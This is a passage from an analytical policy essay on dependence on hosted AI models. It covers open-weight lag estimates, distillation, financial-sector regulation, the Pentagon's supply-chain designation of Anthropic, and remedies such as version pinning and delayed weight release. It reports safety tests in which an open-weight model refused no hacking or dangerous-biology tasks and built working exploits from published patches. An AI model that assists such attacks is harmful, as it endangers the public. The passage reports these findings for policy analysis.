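At a = 2, the chatbot figures give about 0.66 if ChatGPT's five rivals split the remaining share equally. The rivals therefore reduce the harm from separate failures by only about a third, whereas six equal services would reduce it by five-sixths. The cloud figures give about 0.14, the same as seven equal clouds would. Premise 1 of the objection is clearly true of the chatbots that the public uses, but less clearly true of business customers and clouds.

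The evidence is weaker for premise 5, that hosted-only release adds to the dependence. The OpenRouter figures suggest that some developers will move to open-weight models when good ones are available. But publishing weights doesn't give the public a reason to change apps, and ChatGPT still has four-fifths of chatbot sessions after two years in which open-weight models were rarely more than a few months behind.

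### How long hosting holds an ability back

A recall helps only until downloadable models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding how long ago a publicly available hosted model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

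The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with an index of its own, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies the method to cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Ability and date | Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag |
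|---|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| General, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the most capable | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

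The general estimates of how far open models lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. One explanation is that developers of open-weight models train, deliberately or not, for the public tests. For the most dangerous abilities, six months is probably a better guess than three.

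AISI calls this interval preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. It measured the interval in cybersecurity at six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

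Preparation time helps only people who use it. PHP's developers took 71 days to release one urgent repair, which is most of Kimi's 93-day lag. Published repairs can also help attackers. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six Firefox releases.

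The US government thinks the lag would be longer if Chinese companies were not copying. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

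How much distillation has helped is uncertain. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Earlier lags support the second view. Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so a short lag does not require Chinese distillation. If the US official is right, though, answers from hosted models help train the open-weight models that erode hosting's advantage. A host can ban accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but it has to distinguish them from large, legitimate customers.

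### What official bodies concluded

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the main American review of open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. President Biden had requested it in an executive order. The NTIA judged openness by its marginal risk, meaning the danger that published weights add to what people can already do with hosted models and other technology. If a search engine gives the same dangerous instructions, the model adds little risk. Based on public comments and existing research, the agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time or ruling out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

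That conclusion is out of date, but the test is still useful because it requires supporters of hosted-only release to show how much risk releasing a particular set of weights would add. Its weakness is that each release raises the baseline and makes the next one look less risky by comparison, so a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any one step failing the test. At release, the best open-weight model of 2026 was about as far behind the best hosted models as its 2024 counterpart had been, but it could do much more harm.

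President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and his administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, released that July, encouraged developers to publish weights. In the summer of 2026, Washington considered banning open models but decided against it, according to the introduction to Mozilla's report. American policy has therefore allowed developers to publish weights, while the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, a hosted model that its maker could patch.

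The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. It named two of the main ways AI could threaten the financial system: reliance on a few outside suppliers, and institutions behaving alike because they use similar models and data. These are premises 1 and 2 of the objection. The board made a well-informed judgement about what could happen, but did not measure how likely it was. It said it lacked good data on how firms were using AI, and a follow-up in October 2025 found most authorities still at an early stage of monitoring it.

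The European Union already supervises some of these suppliers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities can designate a technology company as critical if its failure would badly disrupt finance and customers would struggle to replace it. They can then inspect the company, demand information and recommend changes. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which also develop AI models, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. If a bank used Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities therefore supervised Amazon, which runs the machines, but not Anthropic, which decides when to change the model.

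Britain gave its Treasury a similar power in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. Designated suppliers have to report serious incidents and test whether they could keep essential services running. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

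Such rules suit outages and breaches, where inspectors can check backups, access controls and recovery plans. They would do little about a mistake that several models share. A European supervisor also could not stop the US government from ordering an American company to cut off its customers.

### When the power to patch is itself the risk

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The two then fell out because the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, determined that buying from Anthropic was a supply-chain risk to national security (The Volokh Conspiracy,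 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Laws on supply-chain risk let the government exclude products that an adversary might sabotage.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which would be unusual if they suspected it of sabotage.

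On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as such a risk. On the free-speech claim, the heading of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech.

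The judges' questions at the May hearing show how the reasoning could extend to other companies. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both remarks apply to every frontier model. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

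The court decided that the department could reasonably refuse to depend on a company that might change the model against the department's wishes. It did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or meant to. The worry is sensible for a military customer, even if the designation was a harsh response, since the department could have bought from someone else. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

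The government wants to limit companies' power to change or disable the AI models they host. Krikorian quotes an administration memo under which no company should be able to "disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that soldiers rely on without federal approval. A military customer would then have to approve each significant patch, which would protect it from unwanted changes but leave it exposed to the flaw for longer while it reviewed the patch. But the Commerce Department's order against Fable worked only because Anthropic had this same power over its civilian customers.

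### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | Helps most with | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Bad updates, unwanted changes to the model | Outages, breaches, shutdowns, faults in the pinned version | Later repairs; old versions take up the host's computers |
| Second provider | Outages, shutdowns of one company | Shared mistakes, orders that cover several companies | Testing and upkeep; another company holds the data |
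| Open-weight fallback | Outages, shutdowns, refusals of legitimate work | Inherited flaws | Hardware, staff and lower quality |
| Notice and appeal | Mistaken or arbitrary shutdowns | Every technical failure | A dangerous model may stay available for longer |
| Delayed release of weights | Long-term control by one company | Misuse after publication | Nobody can reverse it; the developer may lose sales |

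Version pinning can protect customers from some bad updates, but the record of past faults suggests that pinning the weights alone would prevent only a minority of them. Of the twelve faults in the earlier table of exposure times, only three came with a new or retrained model: the flattery, the goblins and the deleted files. The others came from instructions, bugs or the software around the model. Customers could avoid more faults by also pinning the instructions and tools, but they would then wait longer for repairs to those. A reasonable compromise is to let customers pin everything except the safety classifiers, which protect the public more than the customer. A bad classifier update could still reach everyone, so those updates need the most testing. Pinning also lasts only as long as the host keeps the old version running.

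The Ramp figures imply that at least about half of paying businesses already have accounts with both leading companies. A second account is cheap to open and, since APIs usually charge by use, costs almost nothing while idle. Most of the expense of a backup comes from rewriting instructions for the second model, testing it on real work and repeating the tests whenever either model changes. The earlier outage calculation suggests that a backup would eliminate most downtime. It would help much less with wrong answers, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes, or with government restrictions, because a government that can restrict one American provider can also restrict another.

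An open-weight fallback covers some of what a second provider cannot. AISI describes such models as a base that "providers can't change or deprecate", and one proved useful in Hugging Face's July investigation when hosted models refused the work. Using a model that is already public also does not increase the risk of misuse by others. The difficulty is running the model. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla reports, 27% cited computing costs as an obstacle, 24% cited maintenance and updates, and only 17% said the models were not good enough. Open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

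The quality lost by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. Mozilla reports that when experts graded professional work, Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. That means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, so a business could probably manage with Kimi for a few days. But at finding several facts in a very long text, an open-weight DeepSeek model scored 41%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. A law firm that searches thousands of pages might find the DeepSeek model close to useless as a fallback.

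A fallback model may also be less safe. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That matters little for a security team running it on a private machine, but a company that offers the model to the public during an outage would need its own classifiers ready.

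Notice and appeal address only deliberate shutdowns, where the technical remedies do not protect against the misuse of official power. The San Francisco ruling supports part of Krikorian's complaint about procedure, since the judge found that the government acted without first giving Anthropic the hearing the Constitution required.

Ordinary courts are too slow to provide the quick review suggested earlier. The appeals court ruled 206 days after Hegseth's determination, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up in cybersecurity, and the Fable order lasted less than three weeks. If a hosted model is 93 days ahead of the best downloadable model, giving three days' notice would reduce the time a recall could gain by about 3%. That loss would be worth accepting to protect hospitals from a sudden cut-off if the danger builds up gradually, but not if one answer could help someone cause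 a catastrophe. Officials could cut off new and anonymous accounts at once and give established customers in essential services a few days' notice, which would confine most of the remaining risk to users the provider can identify.

Delayed release is meant to provide the benefits of both arrangements in turn. The developer first hosts the model, patches what users and attackers find, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues list such staged strategies among the field's open problems. Moonshot set some precedent by offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model before its weights were due at the end of July. Companies recognized every fault in the earlier table within about 99 days, so a six-month delay would have been long enough to notice them all. This is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has reported, and no evidence about whether a repair would survive if an attacker retrained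 the weights.

The lag can help set the length of the delay. If open-weight models match a hosted model's dangerous abilities after about seven months, publishing its weights after a year adds relatively little risk by the NTIA's test, while publishing after one month could add a lot. But a model may have an ability that nobody else has matched, so rather than set a fixed date, the developer should wait until tests with the safeguards removed show that the weights would add little to what is already available. By then the model may be too old to let many customers leave their provider. Kharazian reports that 69.5% of spending in October went to Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, which a year's delay would keep hosted.
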